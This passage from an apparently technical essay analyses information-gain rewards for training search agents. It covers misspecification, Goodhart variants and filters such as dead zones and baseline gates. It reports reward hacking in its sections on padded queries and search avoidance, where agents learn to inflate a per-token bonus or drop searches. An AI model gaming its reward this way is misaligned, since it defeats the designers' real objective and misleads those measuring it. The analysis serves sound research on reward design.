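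Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raise a broader doubt about what reinforcement learning results prove. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answer. The reported starting score of 49.4% may be too low. Critics put it at 64.3%, according to Graphcore Research's short review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*. If the critics' figure and the paper's final scores are right, the gains shrink to about 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for rewards based on the correct answer.

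Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. The conference abstract of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. The limit does not hold back a token at 0.9, because a 20% rise would take its probability above 1. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are.

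*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to test questions in the model's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark whose questions were not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. If that also happens in search training, a reward could raise accuracy by making more questions answerable from memory, without improving the model's search queries.

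The effect of a reward also depends on the model being trained. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and the results differed. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unresolved, but warns that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. That warning applies to gain rewards because the experiments with IG-Search, IGPO, CIGPO and A²TGPO all use Qwen models and question sets older than those models.

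Even so, the effect seen with random rewards probably doesn't explain the improvement in IG-Search. Shao and colleagues compared a trained model with an untrained one, whereas Liang and colleagues compared two trained models with the same starting point, questions and outcome reward, so any benefit of training itself should appear in both. The agent trained with the information gain reward also retrieved documents containing the gold answer more often, which a random reward would not obviously cause.

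Wang and colleagues ran IGPO with the gain as the only reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5, against 51.9 with the outcome reward alone and 60.2 with both. The gain alone scored higher than the outcome reward alone on all four benchmarks that need several lookups, but lower on all three that need one. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This would be expected if the gain is a poor guide on questions whose answers the model already knows, and such questions are common in TriviaQA. But the gain also did worse on PopQA, where models can recall few of the answers, so the number of lookups may matter more than prior knowledge.

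A direct test would be to shuffle the gains among the queries in each batch before adding them to the advantages. The rewards would vary as much as before but would no longer depend on the query. None of the four methods' papers reports such a run. Shuffling only the gains on known questions would be more informative. If accuracy stayed the same, that would mean those gains add only noise, and if it rose, that would mean their errors systematically harm training.

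## Reward misspecification and Goodhart's law applied to this case

A raw gain reward can score a sensible query on a known question below zero. Training on this reward can also lead agents to search less, or to pad their queries for larger bonuses. Goodhart's law describes only these changes in behavior, because the negative score exists before training begins.

### Misspecification, hacking and Goodhart's law

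*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification as a proxy reward failing to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. We can check for this without training a model, by comparing two queries on the Eiffel Tower question, with query quality as the objective, as Liang and colleagues have it. "Eiffel Tower completion year" had a gain of -0.24. A nonsense query that returned unrelated passages should have a gain near zero, since IG-Search uses unrelated passages as its baseline. The gain ranks the nonsense query higher, so the reward is misspecified.

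Reward hacking is something that happens during optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They also define when this could happen. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

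where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. Let $J_1$ be the raw gain and $J_2$ query quality. If $\pi$ sends the sensible Eiffel query, $\pi'$ sends the nonsense one, and they behave identically on all other questions, both inequalities hold. The gain is hackable.

That verdict is less damning than it sounds, because almost any imperfect proxy is hackable, and exact match surely is too. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies as equal.

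More interesting exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a worse set of rooms never gets a higher reward than a better one. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic then gets a higher reward than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can therefore ignore part of the target without reversing any ranking, but the raw information gain does reverse one on the Eiffel question.

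Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. In a 2022 experiment they cite, optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose that a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and that hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what that policy earned. This definition excludes rewards that were never any good, such as the exact negative of what the designer wants, even though an agent trained on one will do badly.

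Goodhart's law concerns the relationship between proxy and target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accordingly speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants:

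- Regressional: selecting for high scores also selects for the errors in those scores.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the designer's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks the link.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes misspecification as the difference between what designers ask for and what they want, and Goodhart's law as the tendency of optimisation to amplify that difference.

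### The Eiffel gain is a fault of measurement

Liang and colleagues recorded the -0.24 during training, but the explanation does not depend on training. A frozen model that knows the date would face the same ceiling and could show the same drop. If the gain never tracked query quality on known questions, optimisation cannot have broken the link between them. The error is therefore misspecification caused by bad measurement. *Building less-flawed metrics* similarly separates unsuitable data and imperfect correlation from perverse incentives.

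The extremal variant of Goodhart's law is the closest match to this problem, but an imperfect one. In this variant, Manheim and Garrabrant include measurement errors that arise only in one region, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Known questions are similar because the answer's probability has almost no room to rise, so even a good query produces little gain. But selecting for high wind speeds leads into the region where the gauge fails, while selecting for high gains leads away from known questions. Known questions also existed before training, when the 3-billion-parameter model could already answer about 13% of questions like those in its training set.

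A better version of this argument is that training teaches the model more answers, so information gain may fail on more questions as training continues. In *SAAS*, the share of questions answerable without search nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300. Over a long run, that could amount to a change of regime. However, *SAAS* does not reward information gain, so optimising the gain cannot explain the increase. In IG-Search, the share of near-zero gains fell during training, although that share is only a rough guide to how many answers the model already knows.

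The regressional variant could also be applied here, since training that favours high gains also favours whatever errors they contain. But it would then apply to nearly every inaccurate measure used for selection. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* makes an objection that holds here, that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about and that including it makes the definition very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the variant also differs from this case because it adds random noise to the goal, whereas the error on a known question is partly predictable from the baseline.

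A designer can find this fault before training by scoring a batch of queries with a frozen model and comparing the scores for questions the model can already answer with the scores for the rest. This check would not reveal search avoidance or padded queries, because the agent has not learned them before training.

A true Goodhart effect is still conceivable on questions the model can already answer, because IG-Search keeps the query in both contexts. If the agent searched for "is Lyon the capital of France", the wrong guess would probably lower the probability of "Paris" in the baseline, and an article about Paris would restore it. The information gain would rise even though the query was no better. Training could then favour queries that lower the model's baseline confidence in the correct answer. Liang and colleagues do not report this effect.

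### Search avoidance and padded queries

In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials paid residents for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents began breeding rats. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce proxy failure, which they trace through economics, ecology and neuroscience. In their account, pressure towards failure arises when a proxy determines some reward or selection and there are ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal. This can happen without deliberate cheating, and other constraints may keep the pressure from causing failure.

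Both conditions apply to a search agent. Training rewards information gain, and the agent can raise its total by dropping searches that tend to score badly or by adding words to a query that scores well.

Of the effects Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the closest to search avoidance is the cobra effect, named after a possibly invented story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. It occurs when an incentive leads an agent to change something the designer had not expected to vary, which here is the number of searches. Manheim and Garrabrant classify it under the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, although the agent's goals may come entirely from the designer's incentive.

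Reward misspecification alone explains why the agent had an incentive to avoid searching. Later searches had low average gains, so an agent that dropped them was responding correctly to a bad reward. But misspecification alone doesn't explain the timing. The full-penalty run began to drop searches only after about 30 steps, which suggests that the harm came from what the agent learned to do.

The evidence for a Goodhart effect is indirect. Accuracy fell, but Liang and colleagues do not report whether higher information gain still correlated with correct answers in the full-penalty run. Whether this result counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on which base policy it is compared with. The agent scored below one trained without the information-gain reward, but far above an untrained model answering without search.

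Padded queries are the clearest Goodhart effect of the three, because the extra words raise the reward without improving the search results. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and they again class it as a cobra effect when an agent does it in response to an incentive.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of causal Goodhart that suggests a different classification. A reward model learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and optimising that reward produces longer answers that are no better. But that reward model learns a real correlation from its data. In IG-Search, length mattered only because the training formula added the bonus once per token. Nobody had observed that longer queries were better, so there was no misleading correlation to learn. The formula was faulty from the start, but the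 agent exploited the fault in this way only once it began to pad its queries.

### A positive correlation can hide a negative one

Liang and colleagues do offer evidence that the gain is a good proxy. Throughout training, searches have a higher average gain in rollouts that end correctly than in those that end incorrectly, and the difference widens. They conclude that the gain reliably separates effective queries from ineffective ones.

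Some of that difference is almost automatic, because the gain is high when the search has made the gold answer much more probable, and an agent that gives the gold answer a high probability is likely to write it. The comparison also pools all questions, so it can be positive even if the gain is misleading on some of them.

Suppose an agent tries four queries on a question it can already answer and four on one it can't, and a judge rates each query from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). The numbers are invented. On the question it can already answer, the agent's poor queries return irrelevant text that barely affects its answer, while its good queries return relevant pages that contain distracting dates.

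| Query quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, known question | 0.00 | 0.05 | -0.15 | -0.20 | -0.87 |
| Gain, knowledge-gap question | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.60 | +0.97 |

Over all eight queries, the correlation is +0.39. If there were six such knowledge-gap questions for each known one, the overall correlation would be +0.75, but the correlation on the known question would still be -0.87. A high overall correlation may just mean that known questions are rare.

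The example also passes Liang and colleagues' test. If every rollout on the known question ends in a correct answer, but only the two best queries on the knowledge-gap question lead to one, the average gain is 0.45 in correct rollouts and 0.30 in incorrect ones.

Training depends on how well the proxy ranks the options available at one point in a rollout. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a version of this for a method that imitates successful rollouts. When a proxy defines success, the improvement at any given state equals the improvement from using the true criterion, multiplied by two factors. The first, which is never negative, reflects how strongly the choice of action affects the proxy compared with the true criterion. The second is the correlation between the proxy and true advantages of the actions in that state. If this correlation is negative, training makes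 the agent worse in that state, however well the proxy works elsewhere. GRPO is a different method, but it also compares rollouts on the same question.

### When optimising a correlated proxy does harm

An agent can do worse than random on known questions and still do better than random on average. In the example, an agent that always chose the query with the highest gain would send one of quality 2 on the known question, which is worse than random, and one of quality 4 on the other. Its average would be 3.0, compared with 2.5 for choosing at random, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as reward hacking. The agent's average would fall below 2.5 only if more than three quarters of the questions were known.

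Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true improvement over a reference policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and $x$ the rise in the average proxy reward. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. With both rewards in standard deviations,

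$$\text{true improvement} \;\geq\; r x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - x^2}.$$

The formula applies only if the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, because the correlation puts no limit on the true reward of such behaviour. It then guarantees an improvement only if $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. Since $x$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{D}$, a correlation of 0.39 requires a proxy rise of at least 92% of the maximum possible for that amount of change, and a correlation of 0.75 requires about 66%. With a smaller rise, the correlation no longer rules out harm, though harm may not occur. A positive bound guarantees improvement only on average over all questions, so true reward can still fall on the known ones.

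Average accuracy on the wrong questions may reveal little about how well a reward works in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. It compared how accurately they ranked outputs with how much language models improved when trained with them. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, correlated negatively with that improvement when training used a different set of prompts. The paper recommends evaluating reward models on prompts close to those used in training. For a gain reward, that would mean checking the correlation on the training questions, with a separate check on those the model already knows the answers to.

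The outcome of optimising a proxy can also depend on the proxy's largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and treats optimisation as keeping only cases whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. In the case it calls benign, the goal and the discrepancy follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The correlation between proxy and goal then fades within the selected cases, but the goal keeps rising. In its harmful example, very large discrepancies are much more common than very large goal values and tend to occur when the goal is low, so selecting high scores drives the goal to its minimum.

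Errors on known questions do not fit the harmful example, because the ceiling prevents large positive gains there. Lucky search results and wrong gold answers are more likely sources of large undeserved gains. But the theory assumes selection from one pool of scores, while training compares queries on the same question, so a query on a known question only has to score higher than the others on that question. If IGPO normalised the gains in the table separately for each question, the best query on the known question would get -1.21 and the best on the knowledge-gap question would get +1.13.

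## Filtering out the misleading signal

IG-Search never trains on the raw gain. Liang and colleagues process each gain first, always in the same order:

1. The dead zone sets any gain smaller than 0.5 in absolute value to zero.
2. Negative scaling multiplies any negative gain that remains by 0.1.
3. Soft clipping compresses gains beyond 3 in either direction. A gain $g$ of this size becomes

$$\text{sign}(g)\cdot\big(3 + \log(1 + |g| - 3)\big).$$

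The table follows the three familiar searches and two invented gains through these steps.

| Search | Raw gain | After dead zone | After scaling | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | +0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Father of modern experimental psychology | +1.72 | +1.72 | +1.72 | +1.72 |
| Eiffel Tower completion year | -0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented: clearly negative | -1.10 | -1.10 | -0.11 | -0.11 |
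| Invented: very large | +6.00 | +6.00 | +6.00 | +4.39 |

The dead zone removes the gains on both known questions, and the Wundt query keeps its full reward.

The order of the steps matters because scaling first would shrink every negative gain down to -5 to less than 0.5 in magnitude, which would put it in the dead zone. Raw gains rarely go below -3, so nearly all the penalties would disappear. In the order that Liang and colleagues use, the surviving penalties lie between about -0.05 and -0.3. They keep these small penalties because, without them, training would treat a bad query like any other text in the rollout.

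Filtering changes most gains. The shares below combine Liang and colleagues' figures for each step, treating all compressed gains as positive, which nearly all are.

| Share of search steps | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 36% | 28% |
| Shrunk to a tenth | about 27% | about 27% |
| Compressed | 15% | 20% |
| Unchanged | about 22% | about 25% |

### Does the dead zone improve training?

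Liang and colleagues ran ablations, which are training runs with one component removed or changed.

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full IG-Search | 0.430 |
| No soft clipping | 0.420 |
| No dead zone | 0.416 |
| No gain reward | 0.403 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |

Removing the dead zone lowers the score by 1.4 points, about half of what the gain reward adds in total. The full version's score is an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but each ablation is a single run. If runs without the dead zone vary as much as the full version, the difference has a standard error of about 0.58 points, and the 1.4-point drop is 2.4 standard errors. That is less convincing than 2.4 standard errors would normally be, because three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread. After allowing for this, chance alone would produce a difference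 this large about 14% of the time.

Accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven scores come from the same trained model. The largest drop was on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so 2.2 points is about three questions. Without Bamboogle, the average drop is 1.2 points. Liang and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold using results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the seven benchmarks, which may slightly favour the full version.

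Even if the 1.4 points are real, it is unclear whether they come from fixing the error on known questions, because the run without the dead zone kept the negative scaling. In that run, the Eiffel gain of -0.24 becomes -0.024. After the weight of 0.3 and the division by five query tokens, the penalty is a negligible -0.0014 or so per token. The Paris gain of +0.13 keeps its full size. In this comparison, then, the dead zone mainly removes small positive gains.

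The run with full-strength penalties kept the dead zone, so a penalty like the one on the Eiffel query never reaches the update at full strength in any published run. Liang and colleagues present that penalty as a main reason for the dead zone, but their ablations barely test it.

The dead zone removes small gains on every question, whether or not the model knows the answer, so it may help simply because small gains are noisy. To test this, one could apply it only to questions the model answers correctly closed-book, then only to the others, and compare the two runs. Liang and colleagues did not do either run.

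They varied each setting while holding the others fixed. Accuracy changed little across a broad range of dead-zone thresholds, so the exact value of 0.5 matters little. The same was true of the clipping threshold. The penalty factor was the most sensitive setting. A factor of zero did worse than 0.1, and a factor of 1 led the model to avoid searching and score 0.391.

A dead zone gave mixed results in another setting. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents with an extra reward based on comparing pairs of attempts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, adding a dead zone raised average accuracy from 32.0% to 32.6%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell from 45.6% to 44.0%. Both measures improved, to 33.2% and 46.6%, only when the method also changed how it converted scores outside the dead zone into rewards.

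IG-Search gives no reward for gains inside its dead zone and leaves gains above the 0.5 threshold unchanged. The reward therefore jumps at the threshold, from 0 for a gain of 0.49 to 0.51 for a gain of 0.51. Subtracting the threshold from every larger gain would avoid the jump, but it would also shrink all the useful rewards by 0.5.

### What a size threshold can detect

When the model firmly knows the answer, the dead zone removes every positive gain, because the maximum possible gain is below 0.5 once the baseline probability exceeds about 0.61 per token.

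There is no such limit on the negative side. In the Eiffel example, the baseline probability was 0.84, so the gain falls outside the dead zone whenever the documents push the probability below about 0.51. If it fell to 0.40, the raw gain would be -0.74, and the reward used in training would be -0.074. A sensible query would still get a mild penalty. At step 50, the shrunken penalties total roughly a twentieth of the positive gains, and only some of those penalties come from known questions.

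On questions the model can't answer, the threshold discards some real information. Setting the gain of 0.08 for "best picture movies" to zero does little harm, because the query was too vague to reward. The loss matters more for later searches. In the trained model, a third search on a question that needs several lookups has an average gain of 0.31. Individual gains vary a lot, so some of these searches pass the threshold, but many useful ones probably get no reward.

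A necessary first step can also go unrewarded. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent had to look up a noblewoman before it could find her mother's birthday. That first lookup had a gain of -0.39. The dead zone would remove the penalty for the lookup, but the agent would still get no reward for it.

The table shows the four possible outcomes.

| | Filter sets the gain to zero | Filter lets the gain through |
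|---|---|---|
| Gain mainly reflects what the model already knew | Correct removal: Paris (+0.13), Eiffel Tower (-0.24) | Missed error: known answer falls from 0.84 to 0.40 per token (-0.74, reduced to -0.074) |
| Gain reflects what the query found | Lost signal: useful third search (+0.31), vague query (+0.08) | Correct reward: Wundt (+1.72) |

The dead zone is more likely to remove the signal from long answers, because the gain is an average per token. If a search makes a six-token answer 15 times as probable, the gain is log(15)/6, or 0.45, and the dead zone removes it. A one-token answer only has to become 1.65 times as probable to pass.

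Size is also no help against the large undeserved gains that come from lucky results or out-of-date gold answers.

Adding the same filter to IGPO would take some care, because IGPO normalises the gains within each group. In the earlier example of four rollouts on a known question, the gains were 0.13, -0.24, 0.02 and -0.05. A dead zone applied before normalisation would set all four to zero and remove the problem. But if one of the gains had been -0.60, the dead zone and the scaling of penalties by 0.1 would leave -0.06, 0, 0 and 0. Normalisation would turn these into -1.73 and three values of +0.58, the same as without the scaling, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1.

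### Filtering by the baseline instead

The baseline log-likelihood is a more direct sign of what the model knows than the size of the gain, and IG-Search already computes it for every search. A designer could ignore the gain whenever the baseline is above a threshold such as -0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 per token.

The baselines in the three familiar cases are -0.28 for Paris, -0.18 for 1889 and -3.54 for Maximilian Wundt. A gate at -0.5 therefore drops the first two gains and keeps the third, as the dead zone does, but the two filters differ on other cases. The gate in this table works alone, without negative scaling.

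| Case | Raw gain | IG-Search's filter | Gate at -0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer falls from 0.84 to 0.40 | -0.74 | -0.074 | 0 |
| "best picture movies" | +0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Useful third search, baseline -2 | +0.31 | 0 | +0.31 |
| "Netherlands" or "Holland" | -0.77 | -0.077 | -0.77 |

(The baseline for "best picture movies" is an assumption. Liang and colleagues do not print it, but every rollout got the question wrong, so it was probably low.)

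The gate handles the first three rows sensibly. It removes a misleading penalty of any size on a firmly known question, and it keeps modest gains on questions the model can't answer. It also never removes a positive gain that the dead zone would have kept, because it closes only where the ceiling is below 0.5.

The gate fails in the last row, an invented example in which the model gives the two accepted answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. The model will almost certainly answer correctly, but the average log-likelihood is -1.55, so the gate stays open and the full penalty of -0.77 applies. Scoring only the more probable variant would fix this, since its log-likelihood is -0.11. The gate would also stay open when the model knows the answer but prefers a wording that isn't on the list, or when it could recall the fact only after more reasoning.

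This gate still works when the model is confident but wrong. If the model is sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it gives "Canberra" a low probability, so a search that corrects the mistake can still earn a large reward.

In a rollout with several searches, the baseline depends on what the earlier searches found as well as what is in the model's weights. The gate can close because the answer is already in the context, even if the model did not know it at the start. In the longer Wundt example, the second search had a baseline of -1.15, so the gate would have stayed open and kept the gain of 0.74. If the first passage had been clearer, the gate might have closed, which seems acceptable if the second search is redundant.

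Liang and colleagues did not train with such a gate, so its advantages are still theoretical. It would still need something like negative scaling for questions where it stays open, because large penalties there could also discourage searching.

### Removing known questions from the training data

A blunter method is to keep questions the model can already answer out of training. *DeepResearcher* (2025), which trains agents on live web search, first samples ten answers without search to each candidate question from the model it is about to train. It discards the question if any of the ten contains the gold answer. The stated aim is to prevent the agent from appearing to do research while answering from memory.

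This rule is so strict that a question the model gets right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of removal. If a model knows nothing and guesses on yes-or-no questions, the rule will remove 99.9% of them. That may suit a dataset meant to force agents to search, but the rule removes far too many questions to be a good filter for misleading gains. An answer with a probability of 0.1 still leaves plenty of room for a gain, up to 2.3 nats if the answer is one token long.

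*Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) filters its questions twice. It first samples five direct answers per question from Doubao-Seed-1.6, a reasoning model, and drops the question if any of them is right. It then makes eight attempts at each remaining question with a search workflow built on the same model, and drops questions that all eight attempts answer correctly. This leaves 17,000 questions from sources such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The second filter removes questions whose answers are easy to find by searching, including ones that no model could answer from memory. If the filtering model can answer more from memory than the model in training, the first filter also removes some questions that the model in training can't answer.

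*s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a searcher to supply documents to a separate model, the generator, which writes the answer and stays fixed during training. The reward is the generator's accuracy with the searcher's documents minus its accuracy with the top three results of a plain search for the original question. This is an information gain over the plain search, measured in right and wrong answers instead of log-probabilities.

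Before training, they remove every question that the generator, a 14-billion-parameter model, already answers correctly with those top three results. Removing these and all yes-or-no questions cuts the data from 169,615 questions to 70,286. The baseline accuracy is now zero on every remaining question, so the reward simplifies to 1 if the generator answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

This filter measures prior knowledge only approximately. It drops questions the generator could not have answered from memory if an obvious search solves them. It also keeps some questions whose answers the generator does know, when the top three results mislead it. Jiang and colleagues' tests show that this can happen. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, Claude 3 Haiku was right 76.9% of the time without documents and 73.3% of the time with Wikipedia results from the same retriever. When the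 top results mislead the generator, the searcher earns its reward partly by finding documents that mislead it less.

The searcher performed well for the amount of training data. It trained on about 2,400 questions and averaged 58.9% on six benchmarks with Claude 3 Haiku as the generator, while documents from a Search-R1 model trained on 170,000 questions gave 57.8%. Jiang and colleagues report no run without the filter, so how much it contributed is unknown. Their ablations remove the opening search and the step that selects documents. A frozen generator and a more forgiving test of correctness could explain the data efficiency just as well.

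Two systems from 2026 apply the filter while generating questions. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães et al., 2026) generates questions from web pages and uses a language model to discard any that are answerable from common knowledge. *Glasseek* (2026) repairs easy questions instead of discarding them. A model with web access tries each question, and if it succeeds too easily, another model uses the successful search path to find the clues that gave the answer away, then weakens or replaces them. Glasseek also starts from uncommon targets, such as a particular archive entry, which a model is less likely to have memorised.

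### Removing groups with identical results

The filters so far use the model's knowledge or the difficulty of a search. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the results of the rollouts. Its dynamic sampling method discards every question on which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and draws new questions until the batch is full. The discarded questions would have contributed nothing to the update with a right-or-wrong reward.

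The evidence for dynamic sampling comes from mathematics. Adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest improvement from any of the paper's five changes, but dynamic sampling was added last, so some of the improvement may depend on the other four. The need for such a filter grows during training, because the share of questions that every rollout solves keeps rising.

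A less favourable comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75 and took more computation. Its explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a question and leave only worse ones to compare. This explanation does not fit the published design, which drops whole groups and leaves the comparison within each remaining group unchanged. The result may still be right for some other reason.

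When the reward is information gain, dynamic sampling removes the groups in which a misleading gain on a known question has the most influence, though its designers did not have this in mind. But it also removes the groups in which every response fails, and Liang and colleagues most wanted to learn from those.

That would be a large loss early in training, when more than half of the questions produce such groups. On these questions, the gain term for a query averaged about 0.21 in absolute value throughout training. Dividing by the weight of 0.3 gives an average absolute processed gain of about 0.7, well above zero.

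A gain reward would probably work better with a filter that drops only the groups in which every rollout succeeds. SRPO, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), applies this kind of filter after each pass through the data. It keeps the questions that every rollout got wrong, because the model may solve some of them later.

Even then, success in every rollout is a poor test of prior knowledge. All five rollouts may have succeeded because good queries found an answer the model did not know, and the filter would then discard deserved rewards. The filter also misses a known question whenever one rollout fails. If an agent answers a known question correctly 90% of the time, at least one of the five rollouts fails in 41% of groups, and the question stays in training.

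### When the model's knowledge changes

A filter applied only once, before training, soon goes out of date because the model changes as it trains. *SAAS* usually uses the current model to label questions as known or unknown, but one ablation used fixed labels from the untrained model. Average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%, although the agent searched about as often (1.07 times per question, compared with 1.13).

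The threshold affected accuracy nearly as much as the timing did. *SAAS* normally requires two correct attempts without search before it treats a question as known. Accuracy was 43.1% with a threshold of one, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four. A threshold of one probably counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so it penalizes the agent for searches it needed. *SAAS* uses these labels to penalize searching, not to adjust a reward for information gain, so the figures may not apply directly to a filter on gains.

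Lin and colleagues also suspect that old labels do harm. They rewarded one agent for searching only when the untrained model had failed to answer from memory, and its exact match was 34.1%. Their own method, AdaSearch, first trains the model to answer both with and without search. It then labels the questions with the improved model, and finally trains the decision to search. AdaSearch reached 36.0%. A version that recomputed the labels at every step scored 35.2%, lower than the version that labelled the questions once, halfway through. The same order held for a Llama model of similar size. Fresh labels seem to help, but other factors matter too.

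Labeling can take little compute. AdaSearch still reached 35.1% with a single closed-book answer per question. Lin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more consistent, so one sample is almost as informative as several. They also accept any answer that contains the gold answer, so they don't label a fact as unknown just because the model added a few words.

Because of the same problem, Coelho and colleagues avoid discarding questions permanently. Dynamic sampling removes a question from the pool once it is drawn, even if its group was unanimous, but their method returns questions with unanimous groups to the pool. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter search agent and 10,000 questions, about 20% of the questions produced a unanimous group at one step and a mixed group later. By the end of training, about three quarters of the groups used for updates came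 from returned questions.

Some of these reversals are probably luck. Coelho and colleagues sample four rollouts per question. If the agent always has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, a unanimous group followed by a mixed one will still occur in 23% of pairs of draws. This does not weaken the case for returning the questions, but the 20% does not measure how fast knowledge changes.

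A gate on the baseline avoids most of this problem because IG-Search computes the baseline with the current policy at every search. The gate closes when the model learns an answer and reopens if the model forgets it.

### Confident errors and decisions not to search

A filter can recognise a confident error only by comparing the model's answers with the gold answer. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" in every closed-book attempt, a filter that checks only consistency, or how sure the model seems, would classify the question as known and remove it, even though a search is badly needed.

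They can make the reverse mistake and count a lucky guess as knowledge. *KbSD* (2026) combines two signals from answers given without retrieval, because a correct answer may rest on stable or brittle knowledge. It then checks separately whether retrieval provides usable evidence. Depending on the results, the agent should learn to combine its own knowledge with the retrieved evidence, rely on one of them, or decline to answer. The first check matters most for a gain reward, since a document can still raise the answer's probability by a useful amount when the model's knowledge is brittle.

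Removing known questions also deprives the agent of practice in answering without searching. If every training question requires a search, searching every time is the best policy during training, but users will still ask questions that the model could answer from memory. IKEA's balanced mix of questions is meant to teach the agent when to search. Lin and colleagues built their set of 8,192 training questions by the same procedure, for a fair comparison with other methods.

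Teaching a model to skip needless searches is hard even when the training data includes questions it can already answer. After training that penalised such searches, the 7-billion-parameter agent in *SAAS* still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered without searching, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1. Without known questions in the data, the penalty for needless first searches would never have applied.

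Training can also weaken a model's judgment of when to give up. *BAPO* (2026) found that search agents said "I don't know" much less often after training with a reward for correct answers alone, and interpreted this as the agents losing awareness of their own limits. Rewarding "I don't know" replies created a trade-off with accuracy. Removing everything the model already knows from the dataset would give it even less opportunity to learn where its limits are.

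These drawbacks come from removing the question, which a designer doesn't need to do just to get rid of misleading gains. IG-Search's dead zone and a gate on the baseline both remove the gain but keep the question in training, so the agent still learns from whether its final answer was right. The designer can then apply a separate penalty for needless searches on the same question.

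## Rewards designed to avoid the problem

A filter removes misleading gains after they are computed. A designer can instead change the formula by using a different baseline, scoring model or measured quantity. The Eiffel Tower query is a useful test of each change because it was sensible but had a gain of -0.24.

### A different baseline

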